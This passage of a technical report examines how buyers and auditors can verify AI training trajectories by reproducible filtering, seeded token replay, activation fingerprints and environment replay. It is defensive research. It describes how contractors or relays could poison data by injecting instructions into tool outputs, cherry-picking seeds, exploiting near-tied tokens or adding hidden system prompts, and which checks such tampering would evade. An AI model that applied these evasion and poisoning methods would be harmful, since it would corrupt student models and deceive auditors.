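A container image is a packaged set of files, including the operating system's tools, in which a program runs. Tokenisation splits text into the units a model processes, and packing joins those units into training sequences and writes them to disk.

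These stages need some care to reproduce, even when their rules are simple. BuildKit, a program for building container images, can fix an input by its hash and apply a fixed timestamp. But Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* warns that apt-get, the usual installation command, doesn't automatically choose packages from the matching date, so the developer has to point it to a dated archive. Python varies the order of some collections between runs unless the developer fixes the random seed used for hashing. The variation can change the order of a filter's output without changing which records it keeps. For packing, Reproducible Builds' *Archive metadata* notes that archives can record who owned each file.

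Later stages can still be reproduced when an earlier one can't, if the developer saves the earlier stage's output and treats that file as a fixed input. For example, if a model scores each run, the scores may be impossible to reproduce, but anyone who has them can check that the developer kept every run above 0.8 and no others.

### Rebuilding a filter

Suppose the developer collects 5,000 raw runs, ten for each of 500 tasks. Her filter keeps every run that passes τ-bench's success check, unless the agent contacted an unapproved address during the run. It sorts the runs it keeps by name and writes them to one file. She publishes the raw runs, the filter's code, the container image and the digest $h$ of the final file.

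An auditor repeats the step. If $D$ is the set of raw runs, $f$ the filter, $E$ the environment and $H$ the hash function, he checks whether

$$H\big(f_E(D)\big) = h$$

At first he runs the filter on his own laptop, which uses the French locale. (The digests here are invented and shortened.)

| | Developer | Auditor's laptop | Auditor, published image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of the raw runs | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
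| Locale | C | French | C |
| First run in the file | Return-001 | exchange-001 | Return-001 |
| Runs kept | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Digest of the filtered file | e05b… | 91fa… | e05b… |

The laptop's result contains the same 4,000 runs in a different order, because the C locale puts capital letters first. When he uses the published image, the digests match. The check takes a little computing time and needs no access to the teacher. If the developer had secretly dropped one passing run or edited one word, the digests would have differed.

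This covers much of what can go wrong in selection, but only from the raw runs onward. A contractor could still pick the runs that suit him and present them as the raw set. Requiring exactly ten numbered attempts per task makes missing runs obvious, but he could repeat an attempt until he likes the result. Logging each run's digest when the run ends would stop him from replacing the run later, though he could still discard a run before logging it.

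The filter itself may also be the problem. An auditor could rebuild the output of Dang and colleagues' keyword filter exactly, and the student models would still learn to delete things. But the auditor would also have the rejected plans, and their number was the clearest warning in that experiment. If the raw runs are confidential, the developer could give them to an auditor under contract. This is better than nothing, but everyone else would have to rely on the auditor's word.

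### Where the method stops

The teacher's answers are difficult to check by rebuilding. A rebuild is informative because honest builders get the same file, so a mismatch needs an explanation. But the teacher samples at random, so a mismatch between two of its runs means almost nothing. Reproducible Builds' *Deterministic build systems* recommends keeping randomness from affecting a build's output, but a developer who runs each task ten times wants ten different attempts.

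She could save the raw runs and call them the source. SLSA uses that word for something people wrote or reviewed directly, and it doesn't trace the history any further back. But nobody wrote the 5,000 runs, and probably nobody has read them all. A record that starts there would miss any earlier interference by the relay, the tools or the simulated customer. Debian had the same problem when it started from the xz archive.

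Attestation is more flexible than rebuilding because a platform can sign a record of a process that it could never repeat. SLSA allows the subject of an attestation to be any fixed piece of data, and Patchwork, a small open-source tool, already attaches in-toto statements about AI agent sessions to the code they produce. A hosted platform could run the developer's collection program and sign a statement that this program, with this system prompt, produced these 5,000 runs. This would help a buyer because the developer couldn't edit the runs afterward without invalidating the statement.

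However, the platform records only its own side of the connection. SLSA lets a build fetch further inputs while it runs, and the teacher's answers would arrive that way. If a relay substituted a cheaper model or added a tool call, the platform would still sign an accurate record of what it received. To connect the runs to the teacher, the buyer would need evidence from the provider or a test of whether the named model could plausibly have written those answers.

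## Can a teacher's random output be replayed and checked?

At each step, the teacher model assigns a score to every possible token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler uses the scores and random numbers to pick one. The computer calculates those numbers from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. If the developer saves the seeds with her 4,000 trajectories, anyone who has the teacher's weights should be able to run it on the same input and get the same output.

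In practice, replaying a teacher's output often produces different words, because the model's scores also vary slightly from run to run. Fixing the seed doesn't remove this unintended variation.

### Why the same input can give different scores

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. The differences inside a language model are much smaller, but each token takes a great many additions.

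The order of the additions depends mostly on how busy the server is. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Horace He, who wrote the Thinking Machines article, argues that this is the main reason model servers can give different answers to the same request. Many people had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers again, but no user controls what the others send.

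He tested this by giving Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that removes sampling randomness by always choosing the top-scoring token. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

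A tiny difference in scores matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, which is rare. But once the model picks a different token, it bases everything it writes next on different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time and then again in batches. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it. An agent has more ways to diverge, since one changed word can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result.

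*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or type of GPUs can change a model's answers, especially for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain of thought. Mixture-of-experts models pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that the choice of sub-networks for one user's token can depend on the other requests in the batch.

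### Forcing an exact repeat

One solution is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But the kernels are slower. In a test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

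Gond and colleagues measured a similar mode in SGLang, a popular program for serving models, and found that it reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. The mode also slows requests that don't need it. When one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, throughput for the whole batch fell by more than half.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the normal fast kernels, then recomputes them in windows of a fixed size so that the order of additions is always the same. If the two versions differ, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, replaces the next one with the recomputed token, and continues from there. It does this extra work only for requests that require repeatable output. When every request required it, the system regenerated 10.97% of the tokens in the worst of eight workloads and less than 2.5% in each of the others.

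These costs seem acceptable for making a dataset. If 4,000 trajectories normally cost $2,000 and the price follows computing time, SGLang's slowdown would raise it to between roughly $2,600 and $3,100. The conditions for an exact repeat are harder to meet:

- The auditor needs the same weights at the same numerical precision, and the same input down to the token, including the system prompt and every observation.
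- The sampler has to calculate its random numbers from the seed in a way that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.
- The kernels have to fix the order of additions, at least in the final check.
- The GPU type and software versions have to match. If several GPUs share the model, they also have to combine their results in the same way.

If all of this holds, an auditor can replay the teacher's answers and compare hashes, as with a reproducible build. A developer who runs an open model on her own machines could meet these conditions. Companies that host models for others often use several types of GPU and their own kernels, so their customers usually need a check that tolerates small differences.

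### Checking one token at a time

A replay check runs the teacher model on the recorded text. At each position, the teacher calculates scores for the next token from the recorded text up to that point. The auditor then works out which token the sampler would have picked and compares it with the recorded one. A mismatch at one position does not affect the next comparison, because the next scores are also calculated from the recorded text. If the teacher instead generated the whole run again, a single early difference would make the rest impossible to compare.

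Running the model over recorded text is also faster than generating that text, since the model can process all the positions at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. The record already contains the tools' outputs, so the auditor doesn't have to call the tools again.

Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on a common way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. The model's raw score for token $i$ is its logit, $\ell_i$. The sampler uses the seed to calculate a random number $g_i$ for each token, multiplies it by the temperature $T$, adds it to the logit, and picks the token with the highest total:

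$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i, \qquad \hat{t} = \arg\max_i z_i$$

The random numbers follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that over many seeds the sampler picks each token as often as the model's probabilities require. With one known seed, there is nothing random left. The auditor calculates the same $g_i$, adds them to his own logits, and measures how far the recorded token $t^*$ falls short of the token that he would have picked:

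$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

The score $\delta$ is zero if the two tokens are the same. Karvonen and colleagues cap it so that a few tokens with extreme scores don't dominate the average.

Suppose the teacher is writing to the customer with the kettle and has reached "I'll start your". For simplicity, there are only three possible next words and the temperature is 1. The auditor's logits differ slightly from the teacher's because of rounding.

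| Word | Teacher's logit | Random number | Teacher's total | Auditor's logit | Auditor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| refund | 1.50 | 0.85 | **2.35** | 1.49 | **2.34** |
| exchange | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

"Return" is the most likely word, at 56%, but with this seed the teacher writes "refund". The auditor also gets "refund", so the score $\delta$ is 0. If a relay had changed the word to "exchange", the score would be $2.34 - (-0.10) = 2.44$. For "return", it would be $2.34 - 2.11 = 0.23$. Without the seed, nobody could object to "return", since it was the teacher's most likely choice.

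Honest runs produce mismatches too, but usually small ones. If the random number for "refund" had been 0.605, the teacher's total for that word would have been 2.105, just enough to beat "return". The auditor's total would have been 2.095, just short of his 2.11 for "return", so he would have picked "return" and the mismatch would have scored only 0.015. The auditor therefore averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs he knows to be honest.

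### What Token-DiFR can detect

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using honest runs on different GPUs and runs with deliberate faults. In most of the honest runs, at least 98% of tokens matched exactly. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, 97% matched in one honest set-up and 95% in another.

A high match rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because most tokens are nearly certain to be chosen whatever the random numbers are. Between 76% and 85% of tokens matched even when the auditor and the model used different seeds. The size of the mismatches is more informative. The table below gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each figure is the probability that a faulty batch of tokens gets a higher average score than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

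| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

Quantisation, or compressing a model's weights, reduces the resources needed to run it and changes its answers only slightly. A completely different model should be easier to detect than a 4-bit copy, while an 8-bit copy is harder to detect because it is closer to the original. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 97% of the 8-bit copy's tokens matched, compared with 93% for the 4-bit copy, and Karvonen and colleagues say that detecting 8-bit weights takes up to a few thousand tokens. The small change in temperature was hard to detect because honest runs on different GPUs varied by at least as much. When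 the auditor used the same GPUs and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change too.

The researchers also tried Token-DiFR on five public services that host Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, so they didn't need the services' seeds. Two services had scores consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference model, and two of these turned out to be using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. (A dishonest service could behave well only at temperature zero, so this kind of spot check mainly finds honest mistakes.)

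That accidental result is relevant to subliminal learning. If a relay adds "You love owls" to the teacher's system prompt and the saved trajectory omits it, the auditor will replay the run without that sentence, and his logits should differ from the teacher's throughout. He could detect a problem with the prompt without knowing which trait to look for, which the filters described earlier couldn't do. These experiments don't measure how many tokens he would need to detect one short missing sentence, but 4,000 trajectories would give him millions.

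### Finding a few altered tokens

Average scores work well for detecting faults that affect every token, but a poisoned dataset may contain only a few altered calls. Karvonen and colleagues simulated something similar with a bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked randomly between the model's two most likely tokens. They couldn't detect the bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B from the average score, but using only the most extreme scores, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

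To find the altered token itself, an auditor has to know how often honest tokens look suspicious. In the honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, roughly one token in 10,000 scored above 1.9, so the change to "exchange" would stand out. However, the auditor's sampler had completely excluded about one honest token in 2,000. Samplers usually discard the least likely tokens before choosing, and a token near the cut-off can survive on one machine but not on another. An honest run with 2,000 tokens from the teacher would contain one such token on average, so the auditor can't reject a run just for having one.

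*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) reduces this problem by also checking where the token ranks among the model's raw logits. Most honest tokens rank in the top 16 or so, so a token that fails the seed test and also ranks far lower is much more suspicious than one that only fails the seed test. The paper's goal was to stop someone from hiding a model's stolen weights in its ordinary answers, which requires the same kind of check as verifying a teacher's output.

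This should work well against a relay that adds a call to an outside server. The teacher has never seen the attacker's address, so it would probably rank several parts of it very low. A relay that sends a refund to the wrong card is harder to catch if both card numbers are already in the conversation. The altered tokens might rank second or third, so the auditor would have to rely on the mismatch with the seed. Neither team tested edited tool calls, so it's unclear how many such changes would go undetected.

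To use Token-DiFR at normal temperatures, the developer also needs a host that lets her set the seed and discloses how its sampler works. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, allows both. Many hosts speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues describe how an auditor could replay speculative decoding if the host records what happened to each draft, but they haven't tested it.

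### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

If there is no seed to share, the host can send evidence of the calculation. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves a compact fingerprint of these as the text is generated. The auditor runs the text through the claimed model and checks that the activations are nearly the same.

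TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the activations for 32 tokens. The auditor rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude), or if the remaining digits differ too much.

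In tests with different GPUs and software, honest runs never had more than 28 mismatches. When the auditor used the wrong model, at least 125 of the 128 values failed to match. A short system prompt instruction to praise tacos in every answer caused at least 67 mismatches, so the auditor would have caught it every time. Ong and colleagues expect smaller prompt changes or light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

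Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations in a different way. The host and the auditor generate the same random matrix $P$, which reduces a long list of activations $a$ to a short one, and the auditor measures the distance between the host's short list and his own:

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert$$

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so activations that were far apart stay far apart. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, whereas Token-DiFR needed 300, and its fingerprints were 25% to 75% smaller than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy. But when the auditor allowed only 1% false alarms, Activation-DiFR was hardly better than chance at detecting a wrong seed.

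A model's activations depend on the text it has read, not on how anyone chose that text. A contractor could write a tool call that leaks the customer's address, insert it into a run, and have the genuine teacher read the result. He would get a genuine fingerprint for a record that the teacher never wrote. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say that fingerprints prove "reconstructability", meaning that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

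Fingerprints are still a good defence against hosts that use a cheaper model to save money, because producing a valid fingerprint requires running the full model, which removes most of the savings. Someone who wants to poison a dataset, however, probably doesn't mind the expense.

### Replay checks in large projects

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used TOPLOC to train a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on GPUs that volunteers around the world had contributed. The volunteers' machines generated answers to mathematics and coding problems, and the training machines learned from them. Anyone could join, so the project needed to check their work:

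1. For the computation, a trusted machine recomputed the activations and compared them with the TOPLOC fingerprints.
2. For the sampling, it looked at how probable the chosen tokens were. If a small model writes the text and the large model only reads it, unusually many tokens have a probability near zero. Each answer also had to reach the length limit or finish with an end marker whose probability was above 10%, since a volunteer could save money by stopping early.
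3. For the choice of problems, a formula turned the machine's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions into a seed. Volunteers couldn't pick easy problems, because the project could work out which ones they should have received.

Creating the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. The project could check a random selection of answers and penalise anyone who failed. The volunteers didn't know which answers it would check, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

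These measures were designed mainly to catch volunteers who wanted the reward without doing the work. A few altered tokens in a long answer would barely change the overall pattern of probabilities. The formula fixed the problems but not the random numbers used to generate the answers, so a volunteer could answer the same problem several times and choose which answer to submit. The volunteers' machines also ran the tests on generated code. The project checked that reported scores were within the permitted range, but that check alone would not catch a false pass.

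Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes a project closer to the developer's. The company, which also built TOPLOC and INTELLECT-2, used 1,253 contributed GPUs to generate four million reasoning traces. Some of the traces came from DeepSeek-R1-0528, so that others could distill it. That model is too big for most machines, so several contributors each ran one part of it. If the final fingerprint failed, the system replayed the parts to find the first faulty one. A newer version of TOPLOC also checked the Gumbel-max sampling, which addresses the main weakness of fingerprints.

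Prime Intellect reports 37 false rejections, or 0.000925% of the traces. This is encouraging for honest contributors, but it doesn't show how many dishonest ones got through, since a check that accepted everything would have no false rejections. To measure detection, Prime Intellect would need to submit traces it knew to be bad and count how many the system rejected. Its announcement gives no such figure.

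The median check cost about 25 times less than generating the trace again. At that rate, a developer could check all 4,000 of her trajectories for around $80. But the saving may be smaller for agents. Replay saves money because the model reads text that it originally had to write. Reasoning traces are mostly this kind of text, while much of an agent's trajectory is tool output, which the model only had to read in the first place. Neither project used agents with live tools, though Prime Intellect said it planned to add them.

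### How much freedom a cheat has left

Suppose a contractor generates the trajectories with an open model, and the developer replays every one with the correct seed. The contractor can no longer write whatever he likes, but he may still have some choices.

The smallest is the choice between nearly tied tokens. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rounding leaves the next token undecided at about 2% of positions, and they model each as a choice between two acceptable tokens. A run with 2,000 teacher tokens would then have 40 such choices, enough for about a trillion different versions. The estimate is rough, and they warn that someone could look for prompts with more near-ties than usual.

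The contractor can't use near-ties to insert an attacker's address, because the teacher would never have been close to choosing it. He could consistently prefer one of two ordinary words, though, and would have about 160,000 chances to do so over 4,000 runs. Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much information someone could hide in a model's answers, but their limits don't show how much of it a student would absorb, or whether the student could learn a harmful trait this way. The experiments on subliminal learning give some reason for concern, because students acquired a trait from many records together even though single records had almost no measurable effect.

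He gains much more if he can choose the seeds, because he can then run a task many times and submit the run that suits him. That run will pass the replay check because the teacher did produce it. His only limit is how often the teacher misbehaves on its own. If it leaks customer data in one run out of 1,000, he needs about 100,000 runs to collect 100 bad ones, which were enough to corrupt a student in the retail experiment. At $0.52 each, the 100,000 runs would cost $52,000. If the teacher leaks data once in a million runs, he would need $52 million. He can reduce the cost by repeating only the step where the leak might happen.

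He can also choose which runs to deliver. This needs no misbehaviour, as logit-linear selection showed for preference data. Choosing 4,000 of 20,000 runs gives him about one-eleventh as many yes-or-no decisions as the near-ties do. But each decision covers a whole run, so he can select for behaviour that a few changed words might never produce. The number of decisions is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they can do.

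### Fixing the seeds and tasks in advance

The developer can take away most of the contractor's choice of seeds and runs by numbering the ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks and assigning a seed to each attempt before he starts. He must then return exactly 5,000 runs, and she applies the filter herself. If the teacher leaks data once in 1,000 runs, he can expect about five bad runs, far fewer than the 100 he wanted, and he can't try again to get more.

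If she later sells the dataset, the buyer may worry that she tried many lists of seeds and kept the best. To rule this out, she can publish a digest of the task list and the rule for calculating the seeds, then add to the calculation a public random number that nobody knew when she published, such as a lottery result. INTELLECT-2's formula is weaker here, because a volunteer who can register new addresses could in principle keep registering until he gets problems he likes.

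Programs crash and connections fail, so the contractor could discard a run and blame a technical fault. The developer can require him to repeat the run with the same seed, which should give nearly the same result. She can also treat failures that cluster on certain tasks as suspicious. She also needs records that he can't secretly change. Rinberg and colleagues assume that such a log exists and that nobody can predict which outputs the auditor will check.

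### What replay can't check

Replay requires the teacher's weights, so a developer who uses a closed model through an API can't do it. She could resend the same request with the same seed, if the provider accepts one. Rinberg and colleagues did this thousands of times with OpenAI's API and found that the answers diverged at only a few positions. But the two answers can't be usefully compared after the first difference, and a relay that altered the first answer could alter the second in the same way. For closed models, the provider would have to do the checking.

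Even if the model is open, the auditor needs enough hardware to run it. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check the calculation without running the model again. Zero-knowledge proofs could do the same with stronger guarantees, but they require much more computation.

A successful replay also doesn't show that the teacher's weights are safe. If the published teacher has a backdoor, the auditor's copy has it too, and every poisoned answer will match. Likewise, the plans of Dang and colleagues' deletion-prone teacher would replay perfectly for anyone who had its fine-tuned weights. A contractor might instead secretly fine-tune a public model and claim to have used the original. Ong and colleagues expect light fine-tuning to be hard to detect with TOPLOC. Token-DiFR may do better over millions of tokens, since it could detect a change as minor as compressing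 the model's working memory from only 10,000 tokens, but this is a guess, because fine-tuning is a different kind of change.

The replay doesn't verify the observations either, because the auditor gives them to the teacher exactly as recorded. If output from a poisoned logging tool instructed the teacher to send out a customer's details and the teacher obeyed, it will probably obey again in the replay, and the tokens will match. A contractor who runs the tools or the simulated customer can also use the observations to get around the fixed seeds. If he changes a few words in the customer's message, the same seed produces a different answer, so he can keep changing the message until the teacher does what he wants.

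## Can the environment be rebuilt or its observations authenticated?

Replaying the teacher's side of a run doesn't check the tool results, so an auditor also needs a way to verify those. One way is to rebuild the environment, rerun the recorded actions and see whether they produce the same results. If the environment can't be rebuilt, as with a live website, the auditor can ask for proof that the site sent the recorded results.

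### What to save from each environment

How much an auditor can repeat depends mostly on who controls the environment. The easiest ones come first here:

| Environment | What to fix or save | What an auditor can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Container with every package inside and no network | A copy of the image and its hash, the starting files, the clock, random seeds, processor and memory limits | Nearly everything |
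| Container that downloads during the run | The same, plus every file it downloaded | Nearly everything, if he uses the saved files |
| Simulated user | The model's weights and version, its prompt, settings and seed, and every message | The messages, if the weights are open |
| Live website | The address, time, account and location, and the full response | Nothing but reading the saved copy |
| Another company's tool server | Requests, responses, the server's version, the account's state before the run | Usually nothing, unless the owner offers a test copy |

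A hash identifies a Docker image but doesn't keep it available. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, traced 3,620 images that GitHub projects had published in 2023 and could still download only 1,541. A copy of the files may not be enough to rebuild the environment either, since a server that the agent started three steps earlier exists only in memory. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering interrupted training runs, therefore treats a point in a trajectory as complete only if it has the log, the file system and the state of running programs.

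Environments that consist entirely of code are the easiest to rebuild. *AgentMercury* (2026) builds simulated businesses in which a program, not a model, computes the result of each action, so the same seed and actions give the same trajectory. *When the Plan Changes* (2026) tested this in another simulated world, and replaying the recorded actions reproduced identical observations, rewards and world states in all 180 main episodes and 294 calibration episodes. In the customer-service example, the shop's database and tools are ordinary code, but GPT-4o played the customer. An auditor can repeat the lookups and refunds but has to take the customer's messages from the record, because GPT-4o's weights are closed.

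Repeating actions on a live service can also do damage, for instance by charging a card twice.

### Two ways to replay a run

Suppose the teacher fixes a bug in a small date-handling program. Each result in this invented run becomes the teacher's next observation:

| Step | Teacher's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the date code | A function that treats 1900 as a leap year |
| 2 | Install a calendar library, without naming a version | "Installed version 2.3" |
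| 3 | Run the tests | 41 passed, 1 failed, 3.1 seconds |
| 4 | Correct the leap-year rule | File saved |
| 5 | Run the tests again | 42 passed, 2.9 seconds |

Observation replay, the replay check from the previous section, tests the teacher's actions against the recorded results without running any commands. In action replay, the auditor executes the five actions in a fresh copy of the container and compares the results with the recorded ones. This method doesn't require the teacher.

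Suppose the contractor edits the result of step 2 to include an instruction to upload the settings file after testing, and the teacher follows it in a sixth step. Observation replay will probably pass, because the teacher would follow the instruction again. Action replay fails at step 2, because the installer doesn't print that instruction. If the contractor instead leaves the result of step 2 unchanged, writes the upload action himself, runs it and saves the real result, action replay passes. Observation replay will probably fail, because the teacher had no reason to upload anything.

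| What happened | Observation replay | Action replay |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor added text to a result before the teacher read it | Passes | Fails |
| The contractor wrote an action and executed it | Probably fails | Passes |
| The library now has a newer version | Passes | May fail |
| A test passes only some of the time | Passes | May fail |
| The original image contains planted text | Passes | Passes |

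Using both kinds of replay therefore catches most tampering during the run, but not a starting image that was already compromised, which is the same problem as in the xz case. The auditor should therefore get the image from someone other than the contractor, or at least get its hash before the runs begin.

An environment reconstructed from the record afterward is much weaker evidence. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a system that replays recorded tool calls in order, scores how well each result matches the recorded one, and has agents repair the files and settings behind low scores. This is a sensible way to turn old logs into test tasks, but using it to check a contractor would be circular, because the repairs make the environment agree with whatever the record contains. The record also omits much of the original environment. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) notes that a trajectory shows only the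 files the agent touched, and sometimes only parts of those, so its system uses another agent to fill in the rest.

### Deciding whether two results match

The test times in the example will differ on every run, as will temporary file names and process numbers. An auditor has to remove such details before comparing. Let $N$ be the rule that removes them from an observation, and let $\phi$ reduce the environment's final state $e_{\text{end}}$ to the parts that matter. With a prime marking the replayed version, the check is:

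$$N(o'_t) = N(o_t) \ \text{ for every step } t, \qquad \phi(e'_{\text{end}}) = \phi(e_{\text{end}})$$

*Davinci-Tool* (2026), a pipeline for tool-use training data, applies the second condition to tasks that change stored data, then uses models to judge whether the trajectory is consistent. An auditor who checked only the final state would miss a leak earlier in the trajectory, so the auditor should compare every result and log outgoing connections as part of the state.

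The contractor can freely change whatever $N$ ignores. A simple precaution is to remove those details before the teacher sees them, so that the teacher, the auditor and the student all read the same text.

Flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code, cause false alarms that no such rule can remove. If a test fails with probability $f$ each time, the record and the replay disagree with probability $2f(1-f)$. At $f = 2\%$, the chance of a disagreement is 3.9% for one test run and 7.7% for the two in the example, which would falsely flag about 300 of 4,000 honest trajectories.

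Developers usually screen for flaky tests beforehand. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) ran the tests for 33,049 coding tasks three times and kept the 32,079 whose results never changed. *BeyondSWE* (2026) uses five runs. These screens remove tests that fail often, but a test that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing five runs in a row.

### Replaying old coding results

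In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of action replay. They reran the tests on the saved code changes behind 1,929 recorded results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. They tested each one three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core. Only two gave inconsistent results with four cores, and the majority result differed with a quarter of a core for the same two.

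Another 23 (1.19%) gave the same result in all six runs, but not the one in the record:

- Nine needed a web address that the researchers' sealed containers couldn't reach.
- Seven followed a change to the official list of required tests.
- Seven had no identified cause, and the disagreement disappeared on a second machine.

In a separate comparison, using rebuilt images changed 16 majority results.

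At a disagreement rate of 1.19%, an auditor of 4,000 honest trajectories would have to explain about 48 disagreements, few enough to read by hand. But Ding and colleagues compared only whether the tests passed overall. Comparing the text of every result would surely produce more disagreements.

Cutting off the network makes an environment more repeatable, but it breaks some tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) excluded nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, because their tests need the internet. Turning the network back on doesn't always fix these tasks. One of the nine depends on a page at w3.org, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the site now refuses the request.

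Saving the packages in advance works better, provided they include the ones a solution uses. Ding and colleagues tried a cache that held only the packages needed by each task's official solution. The official solution passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other accepted solutions failed. All six passed once the researchers supplied the packages those solutions used. The researchers had picked tasks likely to have this problem, so it is probably rarer in general. For a trajectory, the developer should save what the teacher's run downloaded.

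### How many training environments still work?

Publishing the Docker image is much safer than publishing instructions for building it. Malka and colleagues repeated 5,298 Docker builds that had worked in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still built, and none produced an image with its original hash. Of the 1,096 images whose installed packages they could compare, only 70 had the same version of every package. These were ordinary software projects, but agent environments use the same tools.

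Developers of coding agents have also had trouble building environments when no image existed. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) could use 2,356 ready-made images from SWE-Gym, an earlier training set, but its automatic builder succeeded on only 3,846 of about 6,380 tasks from another set that had no images. *SWE-Compass* (2025) reports that about 2% of its first automatic builds worked and that 30 experts had to repair others by hand. These figures measure how hard it is to build an old project for the first time, not how quickly a working environment stops working.

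Even published images don't all work on someone else's machines. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* reports how many tasks in several public collections still passed their tests with the official fix, and *daVinci-Env* (2026) gives a rounded figure for the original SWE-rebench:

| Collection | Tasks | Tasks kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 98.8% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 97.5% |
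| SWE-rebench | 21,300 | 18,800 | 88% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85.2% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47.5% |

Prime Intellect retried failures up to ten times for some collections, so a high share can include tasks that failed at first. The figure for Multi-SWE also excludes tasks whose tests passed without any fix. Prime Intellect kept only 6,275 of SWE-rebench V2's 32,079 tasks, but it dropped whole programming languages and applied other filters, so that share doesn't measure decay.

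Small, carefully checked collections have problems too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed repair, 12 of them partly because packages, web services or pages had changed since release. The cheaper language models they used as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, so they relied on rerunning each official solution. Rerunning detects a change only if it breaks the solution or its tests. If the calendar library in the example printed a new warning, the solution would still pass, but the teacher would read a different observation.

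Storing the 32,079 images of SWE-rebench V2 takes 26.36 TiB. *SWE-smith* (2025) reduces the storage needed by using one version of each project for many tasks. It needs only 125 images for more than 20 times as many tasks as SWE-bench, which needs 2,294 images.

### Proving what a website sent

A contractor's saved copy of a live page needs independent confirmation, because the contractor could have altered it. An independent web archive can save the page during the run, and the buyer can compare the archive's dated copy with the recorded observation. The buyer then has to trust the archive instead of the contractor. A mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering, because the archive visits the site from a different place and without the agent's login, so the site may send it a different page.

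A tool's owner could also sign each response together with the request and the time, much as a model provider could under sign-c, but most website owners have no reason to.

TLSNotary needs no cooperation from the site. TLS is the encryption behind secure web addresses, and because both ends of a connection share its keys, the developer could normally forge a transcript afterward. TLSNotary prevents this by bringing in a third party, the notary. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, describe the steps:

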